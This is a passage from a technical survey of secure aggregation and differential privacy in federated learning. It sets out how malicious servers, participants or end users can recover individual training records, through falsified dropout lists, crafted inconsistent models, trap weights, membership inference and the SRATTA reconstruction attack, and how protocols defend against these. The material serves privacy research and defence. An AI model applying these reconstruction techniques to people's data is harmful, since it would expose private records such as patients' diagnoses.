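The threshold keeps the server from obtaining both secrets of one participant, but the server can also rebuild a pair's mask from the partner's key. Bonawitz and colleagues warn that a server may reconstruct more secrets than it should if it gives each participant a different list of dropouts.

With 100 participants and a threshold of 51, the server could learn the total of four updates this way, instead of at least 51. It needs the keys of 96 participants and the personal seeds of the other four to remove every mask from those four participants' messages. Each of the 96 must appear as dropped on 51 people's lists, which takes 96 × 51 = 4,896 false reports. Participants refuse to continue with fewer than 51 survivors, so each list can include at most 49 dropouts, and 100 lists have room for 4,900.

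The version for malicious servers prevents this with an extra exchange. The server sends the survivors a list of who they are, and each of them signs it. The server passes the signatures on, and a participant releases its shares only after verifying at least t signatures on the same list it signed. An honest participant signs only one list. Two different lists with t signatures each would again require 2t signatures from a group that can supply at most n + c, so only one list can gather enough.

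### The registry of keys

Signatures don't protect participants if the server can make up the signers. It could pose as participants 2 and 3 and send participant 1 two public keys it generated itself. It would then know the pair masks 37 and 81 and receive all the shares of participant 1's personal seed meant for the others. It could subtract 62, 37 and 81 from the message 85 and get 5 again. No threshold would prevent this, because the server would hold everybody's shares.

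Bonawitz and colleagues assume a registry of signing keys, which prevents this impersonation. Participants sign the Diffie–Hellman keys they send, and the others check these signatures before using the keys. Two participants with genuine keys can then encrypt and authenticate their messages to each other. The server can still withhold messages or lie about who has dropped out, but it cannot read, alter or forge the messages.

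The alternative is to trust the server for a single step, when it passes on the public keys. That is a strange assumption about a malicious server, although it may fit one that intruders took over only after it had sent out the keys.

### What the protocol costs

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated how much communication their secure aggregation protocol adds when updates have 16-bit entries. With 1,024 participants and about a million entries (2²⁰) per update, each participant's communication is 1.73 times what it would be without secure aggregation. With 16,384 participants and nearly 17 million entries (2²⁴), the factor is 1.98.

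Most of this increase comes from the extra bits needed to hold the sum. Adding 1,024 numbers of 16 bits can give a 26-bit result, so every masked entry must be 26 bits long to keep the total from wrapping around. This alone expands the update by a factor of 26/16, or about 1.63. Keys and shares account for the remaining 0.1. Their size depends on the number of participants and not on the length of the update, so they add proportionally more for small models. With 16,384 participants and only a million entries, the factor rises to 3.62.

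Phones have little computing to do, but the server can have a lot. In a test with 1,000 participants and 100,000 entries, a participant needed 1.7 seconds of computation. The server needed about 5 seconds if nobody dropped out and almost 7 minutes if 30% did, because it had to regenerate the masks each missing participant shared with every survivor. These times, like the communication factors, are for the honest-but-curious version.

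### What the proof leaves out

Bonawitz and colleagues prove only input privacy against a malicious server. Suppose the server unmasks the correct sum, 18, then adds 7 and announces 25. Participant 1, whose update is 5, would infer that the others contributed 20, when they really contributed 13. It can't detect the error from its own update, its masks, the signed list and the shares it holds of other participants' secrets, because the signatures cover the survivors' names but not the total of their updates.

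In practice, participants would not see the 25. They would receive the next model, in which one weight had moved further than it should have. Models change in every round, so the change alone would not reveal the error.

Other single-server protocols generally share this gap. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which uses secure aggregation to collect statistics, explains that such protocols typically cannot ensure a correct output because the result comes from the server alone. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, by Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen, compares single-server schemes by whether the server can alter the result. It finds that the Bonawitz protocol does not prevent this, and it lists ACORN and EIFFEL, two newer schemes that check participants' inputs, as secure against a malicious server for input privacy only. "Secure against a malicious server" in a paper's title or abstract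 may therefore mean only that the server cannot read the updates.

The protocol also does not guarantee that a round will finish. A single participant can send malformed messages that make enough others abort, and the protocol does not identify that participant. The protocol does not limit what the sum reveals either, even if the server sends out a manipulated model.

The proof also depends on treating the pseudorandom generator as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random output for every new input. A malicious server decides who counts as dropped only after it has received the masked updates. The proof's simulator must therefore produce those updates before it is settled whether they should add up to 18 or, without participant 3, to 14. If the generator is a random oracle, the simulator can set what the personal seeds expand to afterwards, so that the updates give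 the correct total.

Adding input checks to a private protocol can invalidate its privacy proof, so designers have to prove privacy again. *Armadillo* (2025) points out that two protocols with input checks, RoFL and one version of ACORN, claim privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof. Both make participants commit to their updates. Once the simulator in a privacy proof has published a commitment to an invented value, it cannot change that value unless the commitment scheme includes a trapdoor for this purpose. The lack of a proof does not show that the server can read anything in those protocols.

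### Fewer partners per participant

In the 2017 protocol, every participant exchanges keys and shares with every other participant and must stay online for several rounds of communication. Most later work tries to reduce one or both of these burdens.

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which each participant shares masks with only a small random set of neighbours. The overhead per participant therefore grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of participants. The protocol needs either a registry or a server that behaves honestly while the keys are distributed.

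Participants with fewer neighbours are easier to isolate. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) describe in *Flamingo* how a malicious server could isolate participant 1. For each of participant 1's neighbours, the server tells that neighbour's own neighbours that it has dropped out. The server can then rebuild the keys of participant 1's neighbours, and with them all of participant 1's pair masks. Meanwhile, it tells participant 1's neighbours that participant 1 is online and collects the shares of participant 1's personal seed. Bell and colleagues block this by having neighbours check with each other who has dropped out.

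Their guarantee is weaker than the one from 2017. Because neighbours agree only locally, a malicious server may be able to divide the participants into large groups and learn a separate sum for each. Ma and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 participants, a fifth of them dropping out and a fifth corrupt, the server could learn two partial sums instead of one. Each sum would still hide an individual among many others.

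Designs of this kind still assume an honest setup phase. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) has the server commit to the list of public keys with a Merkle tree, which lets it publish one short value and later prove that a given key was on the list. Participants verify these proofs and sign acknowledgements, but the paper assumes that the setup phase, in which they register their keys and submit their neighbour lists, is honest.

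### Committees that remove the masks

In Ma and colleagues' Flamingo system, a small committee of randomly chosen participants, called decryptors, does the unmasking. Everyone else sends one masked update per round and can then go offline. The participants set up their secrets only once and combine them with the round number to get new masks each round. In a test that trained a network to recognise handwritten characters, Flamingo took about 40 minutes to reach the same accuracy that the protocol of Bell and colleagues reached in about three and a half hours.

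Flamingo assumes that a malicious server colludes with a bounded fraction of all participants, and that less than a third of the decryptor committee drops out or is corrupt. The committee is chosen using a public source of randomness, because a server that chose it could fill it with accomplices. Participants also need a registry. Under these conditions, the server learns only a sum that includes most of the honest participants. With 1,000 selected participants, of whom 5% drop out and 10% are corrupt, the sum covers at least 850.

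In *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024) criticise MicroSecAgg, another protocol with a one-time setup, because each participant uses the same mask in every round. If a participant with a mask of 30 sent 5 + 30 = 35 in one round and 8 + 30 = 38 in the next, the difference would reveal that its update had changed by 3. They propose mixing the round number into the mask, as Flamingo does.

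The criticism is less conclusive for MicroSecAgg. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe a participant as sending a public number raised to the power 35, rather than 35 itself, and that public number changes each round. If the masks are large and random, an attacker would first have to recover the exponent, which is as hard as the problem that protects the rest of the protocol. The attack works against any protocol that sends the masked numbers directly.

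*Aion* (Liu, Jia et al., 2025) replaces the single aggregating server with a small group of aggregators. Each participant adds only one mask, and the aggregators rebuild the total of the masks without rebuilding any individual mask. With 4,096 participants and 8 aggregators, Aion ran over 560 times as fast as Flamingo.

Aion also changes the assumption about the aggregating party. With 16 aggregators, up to five may be malicious, and they may collude with all but two of the participants in a round. The aggregators vote on who is online and on the new model, and participants accept a model only if at least 11 aggregators have jointly signed it. At least six of those signers must be honest, so an aggregator that added 7 to the total would be outvoted. Participants can therefore trust the sum without a proof, as long as the aggregators are independent of one another.

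Reusing long-term secrets across rounds can expose them here too. If participants 1, 2 and 3 contribute in one round and only 1 and 2 in another, the aggregators learn the total of the contributors' secrets each time and can subtract one total from the other to get participant 3's secret. Aion therefore either assigns participants to rounds at random, in groups that do not overlap, or rebuilds only each round's masks and keeps the secrets hidden.

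An optional part of Aion appears to give up some privacy. To let aggregators reject suspiciously large updates, it keeps each mask within a set fraction of the model's values. Unlike a uniformly random mask, which hides a number completely, a small mask reveals roughly what the number is. If a masked entry is 1.0 and the mask can be at most 0.2, the true value is within 0.2 of 1.0.

### One message per participant

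If a participant sends a single message and leaves, a protocol with no other party besides the server cannot protect that participant's contribution. The server could compute the sum with and without the message, then subtract to find the contribution. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou call this a residual attack. Single-message protocols therefore still need helpers who release the information needed to compute one sum only.

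*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) presents, with proofs and benchmarks, a design in which the masks generated from two seeds add up to the mask generated from the sum of the seeds, apart from a tiny error. Multiplying by 7 modulo 100 has this property, although it would offer no security. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 9 and 4 and pick the seeds 11, 4 and 9. Their masks are 77, 28 and 63, so they send the server 82, 37 and 67, which add up to 86 modulo 100. They also send encrypted shares of their seeds to a committee. Each committee member adds up its shares and sends the server the result. The server combines these results to rebuild only the total of the seeds, 24. The total mask is then 7 × 24 = 168, which is 68 modulo 100, and the server subtracts it from 86 to get 18, the sum of the values.

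If the server could also get the committee to release the seed total for participants 1 and 2, which is 15, it would learn that participant 3's seed is 9 and could unmask its update. OPA prevents this by setting the response threshold high enough that only one set of participants can reach it. With a committee of 100, of whom 33 may be corrupt, the server needs at least 67 responses for a set. Each honest member answers for only one set, but corrupt members may answer for both, so the server can gather at most 100 + 33 = 133 responses across two sets, and it would need 134. The 2017 protocol uses the same arithmetic, but OPA applies it to the committee and so avoids a separate round of signatures.

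OPA assumes that dropouts and corrupt members together make up less than a third of the committee, and that participants have a registry or another way to authenticate each other. The committee can change every round and does not have to store anything between rounds. The tradeoff is a larger message. With 20,000 participants, an update of 50,000 entries takes 2.36 megabytes, or about 47 bytes per entry. *DisAgg* (2026) criticises OPA because its overhead grows with both model size and committee size, and proposes that a committee of participants add up the updates itself. *NFSA* (2026), another protocol with one message per participant, assumes that the server colludes with fewer decryptors than are needed to rebuild a secret.

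In *Willow*, a protocol from Google researchers (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), each participant encrypts its update under a one-time key and encrypts that key so that only a committee can open it. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the total of the keys, which unlocks only the total of the updates. Each participant can send its message whenever it is ready, and an update of 100,000 entries takes less than 500 kilobytes.

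A malicious server might give the committee one participant's encrypted key and pretend it was the total. Willow therefore adds verifiers, who may be the same people as the committee. The verifiers check a tree of commitments that the server builds, in which each node commits to the sum of the nodes below it. The committee decrypts only what the verifiers have approved. Fewer than half of each group may be corrupt, and if the same people do both jobs, the two corrupt fractions must add up to less than a half. A version with less overhead, for covert adversaries, catches a cheating server with a probability that the operators can set, such as 90%.

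A corrupt participant can attack too if it sees the messages that reach the server. It adds up the encrypted keys of participants 1 and 2, reverses the sign and sends the result as its own. Those two keys then cancel out, and the total that the committee decrypts is the key of the next honest participant. To prevent this, Willow requires each sender to prove that it knows the key it encrypted. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this part of Willow's security proof. The senders' proofs need a stronger property, which ensures that seeing other people's proofs does not help anyone produce a valid one for a key they do not know. The *WillowFold* version closes the gap and lets the committee check a sum over 8 million participants in less than a second.

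To stop the server from isolating an individual, Willow's verifiers check that it added the encrypted keys correctly. But only the server receives the decrypted total, and it can still announce 25 when the total is 18. It can also leave out honest participants. Only committee members and verifiers need registered keys, which makes Willow much easier to run for millions of phones but lets the server invent participants. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a remedy, so that even a sum with only one real update would carry noise.

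### What each protocol assumes about a malicious server

| Protocol | Who helps to remove the masks | What keeps updates hidden from a malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017 | All participants | A registry of all participants; fewer than a third colluding |
| Bell and colleagues, 2020 | Each participant's neighbours | A registry or an honest start; limits on collusion and dropouts |
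| Flamingo, by Ma and colleagues | A random committee | A registry of all participants; corrupt and missing members below a third of the committee |
| OPA, by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou | A committee that can change every round | A registry or authenticated channels; corrupt and missing members below a third of the committee |
| Willow, by Bell-Clark and colleagues | A committee, checked by verifiers | A registry of committee members and verifiers; an honest majority among them |
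| Aion, by Liu and colleagues | Several aggregators | Fewer than a third of aggregators malicious; at least two honest participants |

*Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu) criticizes Flamingo, OPA and Willow for providing privacy without considering whether the final result is correct. Its protocol uses several servers and, like Aion, lets participants accept a result that the majority of servers support, provided that fewer than half of the servers are malicious. *TAPAS* (2026) needs only two servers. The paper proves privacy even if one of them is malicious, and the protocol prevents the server with the smaller task from getting the other to accept a false sum.

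### What is in use

Several servers would protect participants better than one, but *Distributed HDMM* notes that a single organisation typically collects the data in deployed applications, and that it is difficult to find others that verifiably do not collude with it.

Little is public about which cryptographic protocol these organisations run. Google employees designed both the 2017 protocol and Willow, but that does not show which protocol or version Google's phone keyboard uses today. The results for Flamingo, OPA, Willow and Aion come from prototypes and experiments. An operator that advertises secure aggregation may be running the honest-but-curious version of the 2017 protocol. That version needs no registry or signed lists, and a server can defeat it by giving different participants different lists of survivors.

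Participants also have to trust the software that applies the masks. If the company that runs the server also writes the app, a malicious operator could ship a version that does not mask updates properly. An outside expert can inspect the app for this, which is easier than finding out what a remote server has done with the sum.

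## What participants and end users can infer from a correct aggregate

Participants and end users can learn about other people's data by combining a correct aggregate with what they already know. This is possible even if everyone follows the protocol, secure aggregation hides each update, and the server proves that its sum is correct.

### Subtracting a known update

In the averaging example, the first hospital has 3,000 records and raises a weight by 0.2, the second has 1,000 records and lowers it by 0.4, and that weight in the shared model rises by 0.05. The second hospital can multiply 0.05 by the 4,000 total records to get 200. Its own part was 1,000 × −0.4 = −400, so the first hospital contributed 600, which is 0.2 when divided by its 3,000 records. By repeating this for every weight, the second hospital can recover the first hospital's whole update and try any reconstruction method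 that works on an unprotected update.

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) argues that aggregates obscure individual contributions once there are more than two participants. That holds only while the others keep their updates to themselves, because participants who pool their updates can subtract them from the aggregate. Hospitals might pool their updates without bad intent, for instance because they belong to one chain and share an IT department.

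Comparing rounds can expose individual values even without collusion. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 9 and 4, and only two of them join each round. Participants 1 and 2 give a sum of 14, participants 2 and 3 give 13, and participants 1 and 3 give 9. The three sums add up to 36, which counts each value twice, so the three values total 18. Subtracting 13 from 18 leaves participant 1's value, 5, and the other two follow in the same way.

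Real updates change between rounds, because the model changes and participants train on different batches, so subtracting one aggregate from another usually gives only an approximation of a participant's update. Lam and others based an attack on this idea in 2021. According to *SRATTA* (Marchand, Loeb and colleagues, 2023), the attack assumes that each participant's updates stay nearly constant, and it recovers both the updates and who took part in which round. It cannot separate participants if everyone joins every round. Fixed groups also limit what subtraction can reveal. If ten phones always join or stay away together, no subtraction can isolate fewer than ten.

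### What the finished model gives away

End users have no update to subtract and no earlier models to compare. They can still attempt membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. *DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published statistics, defines it as a game. A defender tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the target's record or someone else's from the dataset. The attacker sees statistics computed from the remaining records and must say whether the target's was removed, which random guessing gets right half the time.

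Models tend to fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones, so an attacker can use the fit to infer whether a record was in the training data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) tests this attack on a model that summarises blood donors' immune cells as a small number of patterns. The attacker measures how much of a donor's profile the patterns fail to explain, and a small remainder suggests that the donor was in the training data. The attacker must already have the profile, so it learns only whether the donor was included. But if a hospital trained the model only on patients with heart failure, inclusion reveals the diagnosis.

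An attacker can extract training data without starting from a candidate record. Besides the image classifier and GPT-2, NIST lists an image generator from which researchers extracted training pictures. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* adds that a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted social security numbers from trained language models.

Secure aggregation does nothing against either attack, because apart from rounding the finished model is the same with it as without it.

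### SRATTA: records from aggregated models alone

A participant or server that sees the model after every round can infer more than an end user can. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *FedMIA* that most membership attacks on federated learning analyse the target participant's own updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) wrote in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* that someone who learns a secret from the aggregate is still unlikely to be able to attribute it to a particular participant without background knowledge.

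A few months later Marchand and colleagues showed how to sort recovered records by owner. Their attacker can be the server or any participant. It follows the protocol, colludes with nobody and sees only the shared model after each round. The attack requires a model that begins with a fully connected ReLU layer.

1. **Recover records.** The attacker uses the division method on the change in each unit's weights and bias over a whole round. It still returns a clean record after several local steps if no other record switched the unit on, because each step moves the weights by a multiple of that record. Otherwise the result is a mixture, which the attacker can usually recognise. In a table of yes/no answers, (1, 0, 1) may be a record but (0.6, 0.4, 1) can't be. No mixture passed this filter in the experiments.
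2. **Explain the mixtures.** For the other units, the attacker searches for a small set of recovered records that would add up to the observed change.
3. **Group by owner.** All participants start a round with the same weights, and a participant's copy of a unit does not change until one of its own records switches the unit on. Suppose five records contributed to a unit's change, but only one of them would have switched it on at the starting weights. That record's owner must own the other four as well, because everybody else's copy of the unit stayed off all round.

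The attacker then merges groups that have records in common. It does not learn the owners' names, but recognising one patient could be enough to identify the hospital that holds the whole group.

Marchand and colleagues' main experiments had five participants with 100 records each, who took five local steps in each of 20 rounds. When the attacker could watch training runs at 20 different learning rates, as a team might try while tuning a model, it exactly recovered 58.5% of the records in a set of small photographs, 51.6% of gene sequences, 47.6% of clothing images and 27.9% of breast cancer records. These training sets were very small, and the photograph classifier was right only about 26% of the time. Larger batches and more local steps weakened the attack considerably, but it still recovered over 10% of the records with batches of 32 or with 20 steps.

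Participants can defend themselves by counting how many of their records switched on each unit and withholding the change for any unit that four or fewer switched on. This cut recovery to practically zero on all four datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. Marchand and colleagues have no proof that the defence always works, and they acknowledge that it might suppress what the model learns from unusual records.

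### Does a crowd hide an update?

SRATTA needs a particular kind of network and many rounds. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) studied what an honest-but-curious server learns from one sum in one round. The server tries to tell from the sum which of two possible updates a participant sent, with the other participants' updates acting as noise.

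The server first simulates 25,000 updates on similar data to learn how the updates of a crowd typically vary. It then picks the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart and checks which of them fits the sum better. Ngo and colleagues tested this with 60 to 90 participants in the first round of training, when the server has the least information. On census data, with a model of 210 parameters, the server could keep its rates of false alarms and misses both down to 0.5%. Researchers already regard a rate of 7% for both as no privacy. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 hardly helped, and the server did even better on images of handwritten digits, with a model of 7,850 parameters.

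The size of the model explains this. Noise from the other participants may hide the difference between the two candidates in any single parameter, but the server can combine the weak evidence across all parameters. Ngo and colleagues estimate that the worst-case distance between two candidates, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is at least 2√(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other participants. With 210 parameters and 89 other participants, the distance is 3.1, and a server that makes its two kinds of error equally likely would be wrong about 6% of the time. With 7,850 parameters and the same participants, it is 18.8, and the server would practically never be wrong. Real models often have millions of parameters and a few hundred participants per round.

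The experiment shows that having many participants does not by itself guarantee privacy. The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, though. The server chooses between two hand-picked extremes, so the experiment does not show that it could detect an ordinary patient's record.

Two months later, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*. Earlier work had shown that the average leakage from a sum falls as more participants join, and they asked whether the sum also protects people in the worst case. If only one of four participants has nonzero values in the last quarter of its update, the last quarter of the sum is exactly that part of its update, however well the sum hides the other entries. This could happen to the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

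Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum can protect everyone only if no single record can push it in a direction that the other records' gradients could not produce together. Neural networks usually have more parameters than there are training records, so this condition almost never holds in practice. They conclude that participants have to add noise deliberately.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy specifies how much protection the noise must give. Let M be the whole training procedure, including its noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

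Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 10% probability without somebody's record has at most a 27% probability with it. An attacker who starts out 50% confident that the record was included can become at most 73% confident. This maximum is 52.5% with ε = 0.1 and 99.8% with ε = 6. A large ε therefore guarantees very little, although actual attacks may be much less successful than the maximum allows.

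Under this definition, analysing the model further cannot weaken the guarantee, whatever else the analyst knows. But each release weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting the values of ε add up, so 100 rounds at 0.1 each give a total of 10. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, point to more precise methods that give a lower total.

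D and D′ may also differ in all of one participant's data. That version suits phones, where each participant is one person. Hospitals would usually protect single records instead, so the second hospital could still estimate the first one's update but would learn little about any one patient.

Training becomes differentially private in two steps, clipping and adding noise. Clipping limits how far one contribution can move the sum. If an update x is longer than a chosen bound C, the participant shrinks it to length C:

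clipped x = x · min(1, C / ‖x‖)

The update (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to length C = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). To protect single records, participants clip each record's gradient instead of the whole update. Random noise proportional to C, usually Gaussian, then masks the largest difference that one contribution could make. Without clipping, that difference would have no limit, so no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

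### Who adds the noise

Suppose there are 100 participants and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, which is a variance of 100. The variances of independent noise terms add up.

| Who adds the noise | Noise in each update | Noise in the sum | Whom participants rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | 0 | 10 | The server, which sees the exact sum and must add the noise |
| Each participant, in full | 10 | 100 | Nobody |
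| Each participant, one share | 1 | 10 | Secure aggregation, and the other participants to add their shares |

Noise added by the server gives the most accurate model, but it protects participants only from each other and from end users. An honest-but-curious server still sees the exact sum, and a malicious one can leave out the noise without anyone noticing.

If every participant adds full noise, trust is unnecessary, but the aggregate is much less accurate. Capano and colleagues mention a Google system for collecting usage statistics that worked this way and failed to detect a signal common to a million users, even with billions of reports.

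If each participant adds a share of the noise, the aggregate is as accurate as with server noise, and participants don't have to rely on the server to add it. *Distributed HDMM* points out that a share is far too small to protect an update by itself, so this method needs secure aggregation to hide the individual updates. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, while Gaussian noise has decimals, so Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use a whole-number version of the noise, whose shares add up to almost exactly the right distribution.

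### When part of the noise is missing

Participants know their own noise and can subtract it from the result. *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that colluding participants can pool their shares and reduce the noise below what privacy requires. Participants who drop out or skip their share have the same effect, except that the noise is then missing for everybody, including end users. With 100 participants and a planned ε of 1, the shortfall looks like this (the values of ε are approximate and assume δ = 0.00001):

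| Shares missing or known to the attacker | Remaining variance | Remaining standard deviation | Actual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The noise is fairly robust as long as most participants are honest, but a malicious server that fills a round with its own devices can remove nearly all of it.

The remedy is for each participant to add more noise. *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (2017) proves that if up to T of N participants collude or drop out, each should add at least 1/(N − T − 1) of the full variance. The formula subtracts the extra 1 because even a participant acting alone can remove its own share. With N = 100 and T = 33, each adds 1/66, and the total noise has a standard deviation of 12.3 instead of 10. With two hospitals and T = 0, the formula gives 1/(2 − 0 − 1) = 1.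 Each hospital must add the full amount because once it subtracts its own noise, only the other's is left.

Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, measured how much dropouts weaken the privacy guarantee. They trained image classifiers with 100 simulated participants, 16 per round, and based the dropouts on records of phone use. A planned ε of 6 became 8.6 on one dataset and 7.9 on another. Stopping early to keep ε within 6 made the models 19–29% less accurate than models trained without privacy. One remedy, from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, is to add enough noise for the smallest number of participants that can complete a round, but then the sum is noisier than necessary whenever more of them stay.

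Jiang and colleagues have participants add enough noise to allow for dropouts, then let the server subtract any excess. Suppose a round has 16 participants and should tolerate four dropouts. Each participant adds noise with 1/12 of the required variance, in separate pieces generated from short random seeds. If nobody drops out, 1/16 each is enough, so each participant sends the server the seed for a piece with 1/12 − 1/16 = 1/48 of the required variance. The server regenerates these pieces and subtracts them. The sum keeps exactly the required noise, and the server never learns the remaining pieces.

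This handles honest dropouts, but a participant that wants a more accurate model can leave out its noise. Because secure aggregation hides individual updates, it also hides the omission unless participants have to prove that they added their share.

According to Capano and colleagues, Google and Apple both combine noise with secure aggregation, Google for next-word prediction in Gboard and Apple to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph. Both have so many users that noise big enough to hide one person is small next to the sum. Noise is a bigger problem when a few hospitals train a large neural network, because larger models need more of it. NIST reports that simple models such as logistic regression often stay accurate despite the noise, and that starting from a model trained on public data recovers much of the accuracy that larger networks lose.

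## What a malicious server can learn while the sum stays correct

A participant's update depends on both its data and the model the server sends it, and secure aggregation does not restrict which model the server sends. A malicious server can therefore obtain the correct sum and still read individual records from it.

Researchers developed the main attacks of this kind between 2021 and 2023, and a stronger one followed in 2025. In some, the server sends different models to different participants. In others, it sends everyone the same model, with weights or layers that keep records from mixing.

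### Different models for different participants

In an attack called model inconsistency, the server sends the normal model to one participant, the target, and a crafted model to everyone else. Training the crafted model on any data produces an update of zero, so the sum equals the target's update.

Suppose three participants each train a single unit on one patient record with two entries, age and blood pressure, as in the earlier example. Each participant returns two weight gradients and a bias gradient.

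| Participant | Record | Update with the normal model | Update if participant 1 is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.7) | (−0.6, −2.1, −3) | (−0.6, −2.1, −3) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.4, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.9, −0.1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | (−0.3, −1.8, −2) | (−0.6, −2.1, −3) |

With the normal model, dividing the first two entries of the sum by the third gives (0.15, 0.9), which matches no participant's record. In the attack, the same division gives (0.2, 0.7), which is participant 1's record. The masks still cancel and the signatures are valid. A proof of correct addition would also pass, because the server added the updates correctly.

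*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how to build the crafted model. In a network with ReLU units, the server can set all weights in the first layer to zero and all biases to −1. Then z is −1 for every record, every unit is off, and the layer outputs only zeros. If the biases in later layers are zero or negative, every gradient in the network is zero except that of the last layer's bias, which is a tiny share of the parameters and which the server can ignore. Under federated averaging, the other participants return the crafted model unchanged apart from that bias after all their local steps, and the server subtracts it.

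The attack needs no colluding participants and works equally well with ten participants or a million. In each round, it gives the server one target's update, exactly as if there were no secure aggregation. Recovering records from the update is a separate step, which may be hard for a large image model after many local steps.

In a quieter version, the server learns a single fact, such as whether a certain photograph is in the target's batch. The server picks two parameters in a late layer and trains the network so that they receive a gradient only if the photograph is present. The other participants get an almost normal model in which those two parameters never receive a gradient. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with more than a quarter of a million parameters, using three public sets of small photographs and 50 target images per setting. The detector was right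 about 99% of the time with batches of up to 128, and more than 96% of the time in the worst setting. All the errors were false alarms caused by similar-looking images. The server needs other images of the same general type to train the detector.

### Making the masks depend on the model

Participants who receive the crafted model can tell that something is wrong because their whole update is zero, but the target sees nothing unusual. If the participants who notice all leave the round, too few remain for the server to unmask the target's message. Checking for zeros fails against the two-parameter version, because honest updates also contain many zeros late in training.

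Pasquini and colleagues propose a better remedy, computing each pair's mask from both the shared seed and the model. A hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the model changes, can be used in place of the model itself. Two participants with the same model get the same mask, and it cancels. Suppose participant 1 in the masking example receives a different model from participants 2 and 3. Participant 1 adds the masks 52 and 90, while the others subtract 37 and 81. If participant 1's value is 5 and the other two values are zero, the messages add up to 5 + (52 − 37) + (90 − 81) = 29. The server cannot compute the masks, so it learns nothing about the 5 from this sum.

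This adds no messages, but like the 2017 protocol it needs a registry of keys. Participants could instead sign a hash of the model they received and compare signatures, which usually takes another round of communication.

*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) uses several intermediate servers to pass on evidence that participants received the same model. The main server computes a short tag from the model with a secret key, and hides the key by adding it to the model's hash. A participant with a different model recovers the wrong key, so the tag does not match and the participant stops. This works as long as at least one intermediate server and two participants are honest. However, each participant sends a masked copy of its full update to every intermediate server, so uploads grow with the number of these servers.

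All of these checks assume that participants are supposed to have the same model. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is false in personalised federated learning, where each participant trains its own variant. It is also false in asynchronous training, where participants work at their own pace on different versions. The checks also miss a server that sends the same harmful model to everybody.

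### Weights that keep records apart

In an ordinary network, a unit responds to only one record, and so reveals it, by chance. The server can make this happen much more often with trap weights, which Boenisch and others introduced in 2021. The server gives each unit random weights, half positive and half negative, and makes the negative ones larger in magnitude. The entries of an image are usually between 0 and 1, so z is negative for most images and the unit stays off, but occasionally a single image switches it on.

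Diana and colleagues describe a related attack by Wen and others, called fishing, which alters the last layer so that one record's gradient dominates the rest. The attack recovers one record at a time.

Trap weights work less well as more records enter the sum, because a unit is then more likely to respond to several of them. Diana and colleagues also proved a limit on any attack that must separate one record from all the others with a single unit. For a fixed number of entries per record, the share of records such an attack can recover falls towards zero as the batch grows, and it falls faster when records have few entries. This limit should protect a large table of patient values better than a set of photographs.

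### Reading an update through the noise

If each participant adds a share of the noise, model inconsistency alone does not get around differential privacy, because participants who send an update of zero still add their shares. But the server can attribute any information that survives the noise to the target, since every other update is zero.

In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), the server keeps other participants' noise out of the sum by filling the rest of the round with its own devices, which send zeros and add no noise. In the earlier example with 100 participants, this leaves only the target's share of the noise, and a planned ε of 1 becomes more than 10.

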